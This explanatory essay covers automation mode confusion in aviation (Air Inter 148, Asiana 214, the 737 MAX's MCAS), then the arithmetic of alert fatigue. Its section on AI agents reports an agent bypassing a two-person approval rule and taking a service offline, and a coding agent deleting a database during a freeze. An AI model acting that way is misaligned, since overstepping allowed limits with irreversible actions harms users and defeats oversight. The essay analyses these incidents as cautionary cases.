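Research on mode errors began with devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. Sarter and Woods (1993) argued in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that automation able to act by itself makes another kind of error possible, because a pilot can cause an accident by failing to step in. The flight management system they studied offered at least five ways to change altitude. It also changed mode by itself when the aircraft reached a target or approached a speed limit. Pilots therefore had to keep track of the system's changes as well as their own commands.

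An Airbus A320 crashed at Bangalore in 1990 after a change of this kind. In the aircraft's "open descent" mode, the engines go to idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose, regardless of any altitude limits in the programmed route. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots could enter this mode in three ways. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off, within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did this without realising how close the aircraft was to that target, so he had no reason to expect a new mode. The crew discovered the mode change only ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

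Designers can look for such changes before anyone flies the aircraft. Butler, Miller and colleagues, in *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, wrote out the rules of a simplified business-jet guidance system as mathematical statements. They then asked a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to prove that the mode never changes without an instruction from the crew. For every valid state *s* and every event *e* that is not a crew input, this requires:

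mode(next(*s*, *e*)) = mode(*s*)

They knew the statement was false, but the failed proof was useful because it listed the exceptions. For example, if the aircraft flew too fast while its guidance display was off, the system turned the display on and selected two modes. The method also revealed pilot inputs that the system ignored in some modes. It can search every state in the model, which no test flight could do, but it cannot show which changes pilots will notice.

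### What pilots know about their own aircraft

In a survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft said its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods followed this up by sending a similar questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Of these, 45% agreed that the flight management system still had modes and features they did not understand. The figure was 54% among pilots new to a "glass cockpit", where screens replace most of the dials, and 11% among the 19 who had flown one before.

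The largest group of incidents the pilots described involved the modes that manage climbs and descents, and another 28 reports were about mode changes the pilots had not commanded. In one case the aircraft did not begin its descent on time because air traffic control had kept it at a lower altitude than planned and the crew had not updated the altitude in the computer. By the time they worked this out, the aircraft had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. The system then flew the descent at 6,000 feet a minute to catch up. Another 54 reports concerned data that the system rejected, often because three slightly different versions of the software were in use and each required a different format.

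Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had problems to report may have been more likely to do so. But surveys can also miss problems, because people cannot report gaps in their knowledge that they haven't noticed. Sarter and Woods therefore observed ten crews in training and found that they soon learned the standard procedures but not how the underlying system worked. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles do during take-off, but fail to apply that knowledge when asked about aborting a take-off.

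They next tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 with experience on the aircraft and six finishing their training. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco while an instructor acted as both second pilot and air traffic control. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse on questions about unusual situations and about what the system would do next.

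| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 gave the correct procedure at once |
| Leave the automatic approach mode after it has locked on | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |
| Name the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both |
| Say at what altitude the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew |

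The take-off error could be dangerous because, below 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the power levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects the throttles. Sixteen pilots described pulling the levers back and braking but did not mention disconnecting the throttles. One of the four who did mention it thought it was just standard procedure and did not know why it mattered.

Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, which made the pointer and guidance bars disappear from the display. Some pilots were looking straight at the display but took several minutes to notice, so the loss of a familiar symbol is a poor warning.

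Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. In the discussion afterwards, one participant said they had been unaware of a gap in their knowledge.

These counts show that years of successful flights can leave large gaps in a pilot's knowledge, because pilots can stick to the modes they know and rarely meet the situations that would expose the gaps. The counts do not measure how often pilots make mistakes on an ordinary flight, because the scenario concentrated on known trouble spots, many of the counts come from spoken answers, and a real crew has two people who can correct each other.

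*Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, by Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, found similar gaps in a later questionnaire that asked 178 airline pilots to explain why an aircraft's automation had behaved unexpectedly. When the aircraft overshot its course after a sharp turn, 83% gave only acceptable explanations, compared with 21% when it missed altitude limits on a programmed descent. A pilot flying by hand can overshoot a turn in the same way, but the descent depended on calculations that the computer did not display. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted who would do well.

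### Where pilots look

Pilots could make up for gaps in their knowledge by watching the mode display closely. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes how researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois tested whether they do. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, spent an hour in a simulator while equipment tracked their eyes. At several points the researchers artificially changed the mode display to see whether the pilot noticed.

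The pilots looked at basic flight information much more than at the mode indications. They often did not check that a mode they had selected had engaged, and often missed changes the system made by itself. Sometimes they looked at an indication without working out what it meant for the aircraft. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman conclude more generally that looking at something does not guarantee understanding it. They add that people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly, so eye movements alone cannot establish what a pilot knew.

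Watching speed and altitude most closely usually makes sense, because they show whether the aircraft is doing what it should, but the warning comes late. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Crews may have plenty of time to correct this at cruising height, but almost none close to the ground.

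### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft was descending at 3,300 feet a minute when it should have been descending at about 800.

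The captain had planned to use a radio beam that guides an aircraft sideways and downwards. That approach led to the opposite end of the runway from the one in use, and the controller warned that it would cause a delay. The crew therefore accepted another approach, in which they had to set the descent themselves. Air Inter's pilots made approaches without the beam only about three times a year, and neither pilot had flown this one at Strasbourg in an A320.

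The path to the runway sloped down at 3.3 degrees. On the A320, pilots used the same control and small window to enter a descent as either an angle or a rate, and a button switched between the two. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* explains that an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "-33". The captain probably meant to enter the angle while the autopilot was set to use the rate.

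The same button determined whether the autopilot steered by compass heading or by track over the ground. The airline's manual told pilots to switch to track and angle early in this type of approach. But the controller was giving the crew headings, which suited the heading setting. That may be why nobody pressed the button. Investigators could not check this because no recorder captured what the window showed or what the pilots touched.

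About 45 seconds passed between the start of the descent and the impact. The aircraft had come out of its turn to the left of the correct course, and both pilots were concentrating on getting it back. They also had to lower the wheels and extend the flaps. Their navigation screen showed a clear map but no side view of the path or the high ground, so their sideways position was easier to follow than their descent. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it, but neither pilot corrected the descent rate.

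The Commission could not establish the cause, but it considered a mode mix-up or a wrongly entered value "quite probable" and an equipment fault "very improbable". It also criticised the crew, who barely spoke to each other and left out many required checks. The aircraft had no ground-proximity warning system; Air Inter had declined to fit one after trials produced too many false alarms. Such a system would have sounded 18 seconds before impact, and the Commission thought the crew was highly likely to have reacted.

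Air Inter had not simply handed its pilots a new machine. It had set up a separate organisation for the A320 and a preparatory course on modern electronics, and the Commission ranked its training among the best in the world. Even so, parts of the work still reflected older aircraft:

- The manual required the second pilot to announce mode changes, but nobody had to read out the selected descent angle or rate. The new window therefore had no spoken check, and the crew also missed six announcements that the manual did require.
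- The training assumed that pilots' skill at approaches without the beam would transfer to the A320 "with no particular problems". But the aircraft had a new way to control the descent, with its own risks of error. Some other airlines had banned it rather than teach it.
- No rule prevented the airline from pairing two people who were new to the aircraft. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61.

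Three months later, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who each had fewer than 300 hours on that type of aircraft. The display also changed to show a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", which is much harder to mistake for 3.3 degrees.

The Commission of Investigation explained in *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) why better discipline would not be enough. Something could always disrupt a crew's cross-checking, whatever their training, and the design seemed to make mix-ups more likely and to give pilots a poor chance of noticing them. Butler and colleagues cite a magazine's 1995 list of 184 incidents and accidents involving mode awareness, including this one. The list does not include the number of flights, so a rate cannot be calculated from it.

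### China Airlines 140 and Asiana 214

In April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the first officer accidentally triggered the mode for abandoning a landing. The aircraft began to add power and level off. The crew switched on the autopilot with that mode still active. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to continue the descent, while the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to raise the nose. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When they tried to climb away, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people aboard.

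Japan's accident investigators found that the crew had not understood how the autopilot would respond in this mode. Pushing hard on the wheel made the pilot and the autopilot work against each other, though a pilot might reasonably expect it to overrule the autopilot. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have let the push disconnect the autopilot, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

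In July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. The captain at the controls was experienced but new to the 777. The aircraft was too high, so he selected a mode to help it descend. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they needed to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the power levers back. The automatic throttle then switched to "hold" mode and stopped controlling the speed, but he believed it would still do so. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed before anyone acted effectively.

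The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the crew for mismanaging the approach and not watching the speed. It also listed the automation's complexity, and its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, as contributing factors. Dividing the blame this way seems fair. The speed was on the display throughout, and pilots have to watch it on every landing, but an automatic throttle that nearly always protects the speed gives them less practice at noticing when it doesn't.

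### Are the newer cockpits safer?

Accident reports cannot show whether the newer cockpits prevented more accidents than they caused. To examine this for light aircraft, the NTSB in 2010 compared aircraft with conventional dials to aircraft with electronic displays, using more than 8,000 single-engine aircraft built between 2002 and 2006. In 2006 and 2007, those with electronic displays had 1.03 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while those with dials had 0.43. The NTSB concluded that the new displays had not measurably improved safety and called for training on the particular equipment in each aircraft.

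This seemingly large difference may partly reflect how owners used the two groups of aircraft. The accident flights with electronic displays were more often long, single-pilot trips on instruments, while those with dials were more often training flights. A long trip in poor weather is more likely to end in a fatal crash whatever the display. The study also compared whole cockpits and did not measure mode confusion. It is better evidence that new equipment does not automatically improve safety than that the displays caused deaths.

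Automation has helped in airline flying, where there are usually two trained pilots, regular simulator checks and strict procedures. Woods and Sarter, who write mostly about automation's problems, accept that it has had positive effects on safety and that most misunderstandings between crews and automation have no significant consequences. Mauro and colleagues credit it with reducing the effects of fatigue and making navigation more precise. *Effects of the automation level on gaze behavior* attributes part of the improvement in flight safety to the lower workload and better awareness that automation brings.

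The clearest figures concern automatic ground-proximity warnings. According to the FAA, US crews flew working aircraft into the ground an average of 2.8 times a year in the five years before 1975, when the regulator required the warnings. From 1979 to 1989 there were three such crashes in total. Other improvements may have contributed, and a warning is simpler to use than a flight management system. Still, mode confusion is a drawback of automation that airlines and manufacturers can reduce, and it does not justify a return to older cockpits.

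### AI agents and their settings

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks for a user, such as editing files or making purchases, often in several steps. Its settings can work like the button on the A320. Suppose an employee asks an agent to "clean up the customer list". Under one setting, the agent proposes changes and waits for approval. Under another, it deletes records immediately. If the employee is wrong about which setting is active, the request will have a very different effect from the one they expected.

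*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. It also records whether a person took part in each step or the agent worked by itself for longer stretches. All 12 kinds occurred at both levels of independence, but when agents worked more independently, nobody could undo some of the actions, and some of the harm reached people who had never used the agent.

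Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model, doing the same task, can fail differently depending on how an organisation has set it up. This is plausible, but they inferred it by comparing different incidents, known mostly from media reports, and did not run the same task under two setups.

Two of their examples resemble the aviation cases. In 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a software fault with access it had inherited from an engineer. It bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The agent apparently got this access through the engineer's account, without anyone deciding that an agent should have it. This is like an indirect mode change, where an action taken for one purpose also changes what the system can do. It is also a hazard of adding an agent to an existing workflow, because the company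 had set those access rights for a person.

In the other case, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a business founder's database during a freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The founder had good reason to think the data was safe, but the freeze evidently did not prevent the agent from acting. It was therefore less binding than an autopilot mode. When a pilot selects a rate of descent, the autopilot follows it unless something fails or another rule takes over. An instruction to an agent may influence what it does without making other actions impossible. Users therefore need to know which limits the software enforces and which are only requests.

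The comparison with cockpits is still largely an analogy. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while agents take open-ended requests from ordinary users. An agent may also respond differently to the same request under the same settings, so a user learns less from knowing its mode than a pilot would. Incident reports seldom record approval rules, background activity or the range of permitted actions consistently, so nobody can work out from them how many of the 695 cases involved a user who was wrong about the settings.

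An experiment like the 747-400 one would give better evidence. Researchers could change an agent's permissions partway through a task, see who noticed, and ask users what the agent could now do without approval. Until someone does this at scale, organisations can reasonably copy the inexpensive A320 fix and make risky settings look different from safe ones. An agent about to delete 400 records could show that number, and whether anyone can restore them, next to the start button. A small label elsewhere on the screen would probably do less, since even professional pilots often overlooked theirs.

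## What went wrong when the Boeing 737 was given a new automatic function?

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function repeatedly pushed their noses down. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was a fixed control rule, not AI. Boeing added it to a cockpit whose basic design dates from the 1960s and relied on pilots to handle any malfunction with a procedure they already knew.

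According to *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, the 737 has separate sensors, computers and displays for the captain on the left and the first officer on the right. If one side fails, the crew can fly with the other, but they first have to work out which side is wrong. Boeing kept this arrangement in the MAX and fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. Boeing added an automatic function, MCAS, to counter this tendency by adjusting the horizontal stabiliser at the tail.

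Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the previous model, the 737 NG, to the MAX with a short computer course and no simulator training. MCAS suited this aim because it made the MAX handle like the NG. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* reports that Boeing planned to downplay MCAS and rejected an indicator light for it. The pilots of the first aircraft to crash did not know that MCAS existed. Pilots who are not told about a function, even one they should never notice, have no reason to suspect it when it fails.

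### How MCAS worked

A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack. MCAS used only one of the two at a time, and it worked as follows:

1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted and the measured angle exceeded a limit that depended on speed.
2. It then moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, for up to about ten seconds.
3. Once the measured angle fell below the limit, it moved the stabiliser back.
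4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

If a faulty sensor keeps reading high, the third step never happens and the cycle continues. Pilots also have to undo each movement completely. If they undo only two-thirds of each one, three cycles leave the tail as far out of place as a single uncorrected movement.

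MCAS became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for moderately high speeds, then revised it in 2016 to work at low speeds too. Gates, Miletich and colleagues reported in the *Seattle Times* that by the time the MAX entered service, MCAS could move the tail more than four times as far as the first safety analysis stated. That analysis also overlooked that MCAS could restart after each response from the pilot.

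MCAS also changed what happened when a pilot pulled back on the control column. If the autopilot wrongly trims the nose down, pulling back triggers a switch under the cockpit floor that stops the trim motor. MCAS disabled this switch because it was designed to act while the pilot was pulling back, so pilots who did not know which system was moving the tail could not predict whether pulling would stop it. Barshi and colleagues class this as a form of mode error. They found the conflict by mapping the system's states, as Andre and Degani had done for the cruise control, but they did so after two crashes had made it easier to know where to look.

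### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Manufacturers rate each failure by its severity, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* from September 2019. Gates and colleagues reported a higher rating, "hazardous", and noted that even that rating should have ruled out relying on one sensor. The NTSB's account of the rating for normal flight is more reliable because the NTSB had reviewed Boeing's analysis.

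The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and, if the movement continued, treat it as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure. That procedure was to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttles, turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand with a wheel.

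FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. But the reasoning was partly circular. Boeing could rate the hazard as moderate because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. That rating then meant weaker requirements for the equipment, procedures and training that would help them do so.

### What the crews faced

The first crew to encounter the fault landed safely. On a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. After MCAS had lowered the nose several times, the captain turned off the motor with the cutout switches. He turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, and he turned it off again. The crew trimmed with the wheel for the rest of the flight. The captain then told an engineer about the airspeed, altitude and control-feel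 warnings, but the maintenance log contained no record of the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser procedure.

The next morning, Lion Air flight 610 took off in the same aircraft with a different crew. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and seconds later the crew received warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS was not yet active. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed but got no response, and the first officer then had trouble finding the checklist.

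When the crew retracted the flaps, a normal step after take-off, MCAS became active. The captain had them extended again, which stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out, but the crew retracted them again. Over the next six minutes, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the thumb switches without telling the first officer. He then handed over control, the first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

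Barshi and colleagues suggest that fear and the constant shaking left the pilots less able to reason through a complicated fault. This is plausible and would explain why a captain might correct the same problem 20 times without naming it. But it is an interpretation, inferred from the published transcript and general research on anxiety.

On 7 November the FAA ordered that the MAX flight manual include a description of the repeated nose-down movements a faulty sensor could cause, and an instruction to turn off the motor with the cutout switches and leave it off. Four months later, just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the plane's left sensor began to read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS moved the tail for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. After a second activation, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used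 them.

The switches also cut off the pilots' own electric trim. The aircraft still tended to descend, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column. According to the preliminary Ethiopian report, the first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain it was not working. About half a minute before impact, the thumb switches moved the tail briefly, which suggests the crew had turned the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard. Unlike the Lion Air crew, these pilots had access to the written instructions, so a lack of information does not fully explain the crash.

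### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, as MCAS would. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS, so the pilots in the tests saw far fewer signs of trouble than the pilots in the accidents.

| Sign of trouble | Boeing's tests | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted nose-down movement and heavier controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
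| Stick shaker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Airspeed and altitude warnings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Master Caution alert | No | Not reported | Yes |

The extra warnings were cues for procedures that do not direct the crew to the stabiliser. Pilots are meant to respond to a stick shaker by lowering the nose, and to disagreeing airspeeds by working through a long checklist. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous warnings would affect pilots' responses. Regulators had known about the general problem since at least 1996, when an FAA report cited by the NTSB warned that the variety of warnings in some aircraft could make it hard to find the main failure.

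The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing and the makers of other US airliners review every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of all the warnings a crew might receive. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, and to require systems that show pilots which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

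The MCAS case is relevant to AI because it involved an untested assumption that people would correct the system's errors. How MCAS itself worked has little relevance, since it did not learn or interpret anything. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve payments and rate a wrong approval as a minor risk because a clerk will stop it. The bank tests this by showing clerks one bad payment on a quiet day. But a corrupted customer file might produce 40 bad approvals, lock some accounts and prompt many calls, all within an hour. The bank would have learned little from its test about whether the clerks could cope with that.

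### How much did maintenance and the crews contribute?

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Some concerned maintenance. The left sensor was a second-hand replacement, and a repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated it. According to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), investigators could not establish that the sensor had passed its installation check, and they suspected that photographs offered as proof came from a different aircraft. The October maintenance logs were also missing 31 pages.

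Better maintenance would probably have prevented this crash. But designers have to expect that a vane on the outside of an aircraft will sometimes fail, whether from poor repairs or a bird strike. One such failure should not have been able to start a sequence of events whose safe outcome depended on the crew diagnosing the problem quickly.

The Ethiopian crash led to an open dispute between governments. Ethiopia's final report gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a faulty sensor reading. Unusually, the NTSB (2022) published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. French investigators then added similar criticisms, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Both agencies accepted that MCAS had played a part, but thought Ethiopia had paid too little attention to how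 the crew flew the aircraft, including their leaving the engines at take-off power. This let the speed build up, which made the trim wheel harder to turn.

They also disagreed about the sensor. Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault dating from manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the vane. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation believed the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design.

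Boeing's safety assessment assumed that trained crews would respond correctly and promptly. The NTSB found that the crews of all three flights responded in different ways and that none matched the assumptions. The critics are probably right that a crew could have saved the Ethiopian flight, since the earlier Lion Air crew dealt with a similar fault and landed safely. But even that crew needed several activations to recognise the problem, and then switched the motor back on. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail. The NTSB's 2019 report also did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it does not show how much difference better flying would have made.

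### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS so that it stays off if the two sensors disagree, which is safer in this case because the aircraft can fly without it. According to Boeing, MCAS now activates only once in response to a faulty reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training for MAX pilots, which Boeing had tried to avoid.

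Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a further set of protections that engineers developed later. Software checks whether each vane behaves as expected in five situations. At take-off, for example, the reading should briefly rise as the nose lifts. If a vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. The pilots see "AOA FAIL" with the faulty side identified, so they no longer have to work through a long checklist to find it. They can also turn off a false stick shaker, a change that Canada's regulator had demanded because the noise and vibration interfered with flying.

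Boeing's engineers reviewed several million flight records and concluded that these checks would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is encouraging, but it is the manufacturer's own analysis and covers only past failures. Pilots may benefit most from the clearer warning, because it identifies the broken part and not just its effects.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It added requirements for safety assessments and for evaluating human factors (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew.

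### The dispute over crew alerts

The same law gave Boeing two years to certify its remaining MAX models before they would need a modern crew-alerting system. Such a system separates urgent warnings from less important ones and helps pilots decide what to do first. Boeing's other current airliners have one, but the 737 still uses an older set of separate lights and messages. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest MAX models, both missed the deadline.

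Boeing argued that pilots who move between MAX models are safer if every model has the same alerts. The victims' families and the union representing American Airlines' pilots opposed an extension. Boeing's argument has some merit, since small differences between versions of a cockpit do cause mistakes. But the same argument would apply to every future 737, so the older system might never be replaced. Fitting new functions into a familiar cockpit had also led to MCAS.

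In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX from the full alerting requirement by limiting it to designs submitted on or after 27 December 2020. In return, it required every MAX to have the improved angle-of-attack system and a way to turn off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalent changes, as the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out. These changes address the fault behind both crashes, but they offer less protection against a different failure that sets off several warnings at once, because the crew would still have to decide which to deal with first.

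The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, with deliveries expected to begin in 2027 (Vasile, 2026, *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*). That approval started the deadlines for safety changes to the rest of the fleet. The law requires Boeing, as holder of the type certificate, to pay for the changes (EconoTimes, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines*). From 20 October 2027, the FAA cannot approve a newly built MAX for service without the changes. Airlines can keep flying older US-registered MAX aircraft without them until 20 October 2029, almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

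## Why do people stop responding to alerts?

The 737 MAX crews faced several warnings within seconds. In most workplaces, alerts arrive over months or years, and people come to act on few of them, mainly because most are wrong, repeated or useless to the person who gets them, and checking each one takes time. Dismissing them is often sensible, but people can then dismiss the few that matter, as the doctor and pharmacist at UCSF did. AI tools that predict rare events are especially likely to cause this problem, even when they are fairly accurate.

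### How often an alert is right

An alert's positive predictive value depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of people without the condition who do not. Prevalence is the share of people screened who have the condition.

Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have, using a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

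- Of the 20 patients with the condition, 16 trigger an alert and 4 do not.
- Of the 980 patients without it, 98 trigger a false alarm.
- Staff receive 114 alerts, and 16 ÷ 114 = 14% of them are right.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The tool classifies about 90% of patients correctly, yet six out of seven alerts are wrong because patients without the condition outnumber those with it 49 to 1. Even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

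| Change to the example | True alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 99% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Prevalence rises to 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Finding every sick patient barely increases the share of alerts that are correct. Higher specificity increases that share a great deal, but a hospital usually has to raise the alert threshold to achieve that specificity, which makes the tool miss more real cases. Prevalence matters just as much, so the same software can work well in intensive care, where many patients have the condition, and badly on an ordinary ward.

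A tool that recalculates a patient's score every 15 minutes has 96 chances a day to cause a false alarm. If those chances were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per update would give about 9% of healthy patients at least one false alarm a day. Real scores change little in 15 minutes, so the true figure would be lower. Still, staff will see more false alarms than a specificity measured on single readings suggests.

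### What a second tool adds

Now suppose the hospital buys a second tool, equally accurate, for a different condition that is equally common. Staff receive another 114 alerts. The share that is right stays at 14%, so someone evaluating either tool would find nothing wrong. But if each alert takes five minutes to check, staff now spend 19 hours checking alerts for these 1,000 patients instead of 9.5. Unless the hospital adds staff, they have to take the extra time from other work or spend less time on each alert.

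If the hospital adds a second tool for the same condition and the two tools make their mistakes independently, at least one of them flags 19 of the 20 sick patients and 186 of the 980 healthy ones. The hospital finds three more cases than with one tool, but 88 more healthy patients get false alarms, and the positive predictive value falls to 9%. If the hospital alerted staff only when both tools flagged a patient, there would be about 13 true alerts and 10 false ones. The positive predictive value would be 57%, but the hospital would miss seven cases instead of the four it misses with one tool. Tools that read the same patient record tend to make the same mistakes, so real results would probably be closer to those of a single tool.

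The same arithmetic applies to software that flags suspicious payments or possible cyberattacks. In each case, the department that buys a tool usually considers only that tool's alerts, but the person receiving them has to handle the alerts from every tool.

### Overload, desensitisation and distrust

Researchers have proposed different explanations for alert fatigue, which call for different remedies. One is overload, in which people get more information than they have time to sort and so cannot separate the useful alerts from the rest. An organisation can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts. Another is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar. This would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

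Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They used the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received about 1.6 million alerts over 430,803 visits, nearly four per visit. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and the rest warned of drug interactions and allergies. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

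The results fit overload better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference. A full schedule therefore seemed to matter less than the number of alerts per visit.

If each extra reminder causes a 30% drop in the acceptance rate, then going beyond about three per visit reduces the total number that a clinician acts on. Suppose a clinician receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, which is close to the typical rate in the study. Over 100 visits, the clinician accepts 60. With four reminders per visit, the rate falls to 14% and the number accepted to 56. With five, the number accepted falls to about 49.

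More reminders and more repeats may not fully explain why clinicians ignore them, however. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another, and a reminder that a clinician ignores may well come back at the next visit. So ignoring reminders could also lead to more reminders and more repeats.

One study tested for desensitisation by tracking how 46 clinicians responded to six new reminders. Acceptance did not peak early and then decline, as it should have if familiarity was the problem. But six reminders are not many, and these clinicians already received thousands of others a year, so they may have tired of the format before the new ones arrived. In an earlier study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

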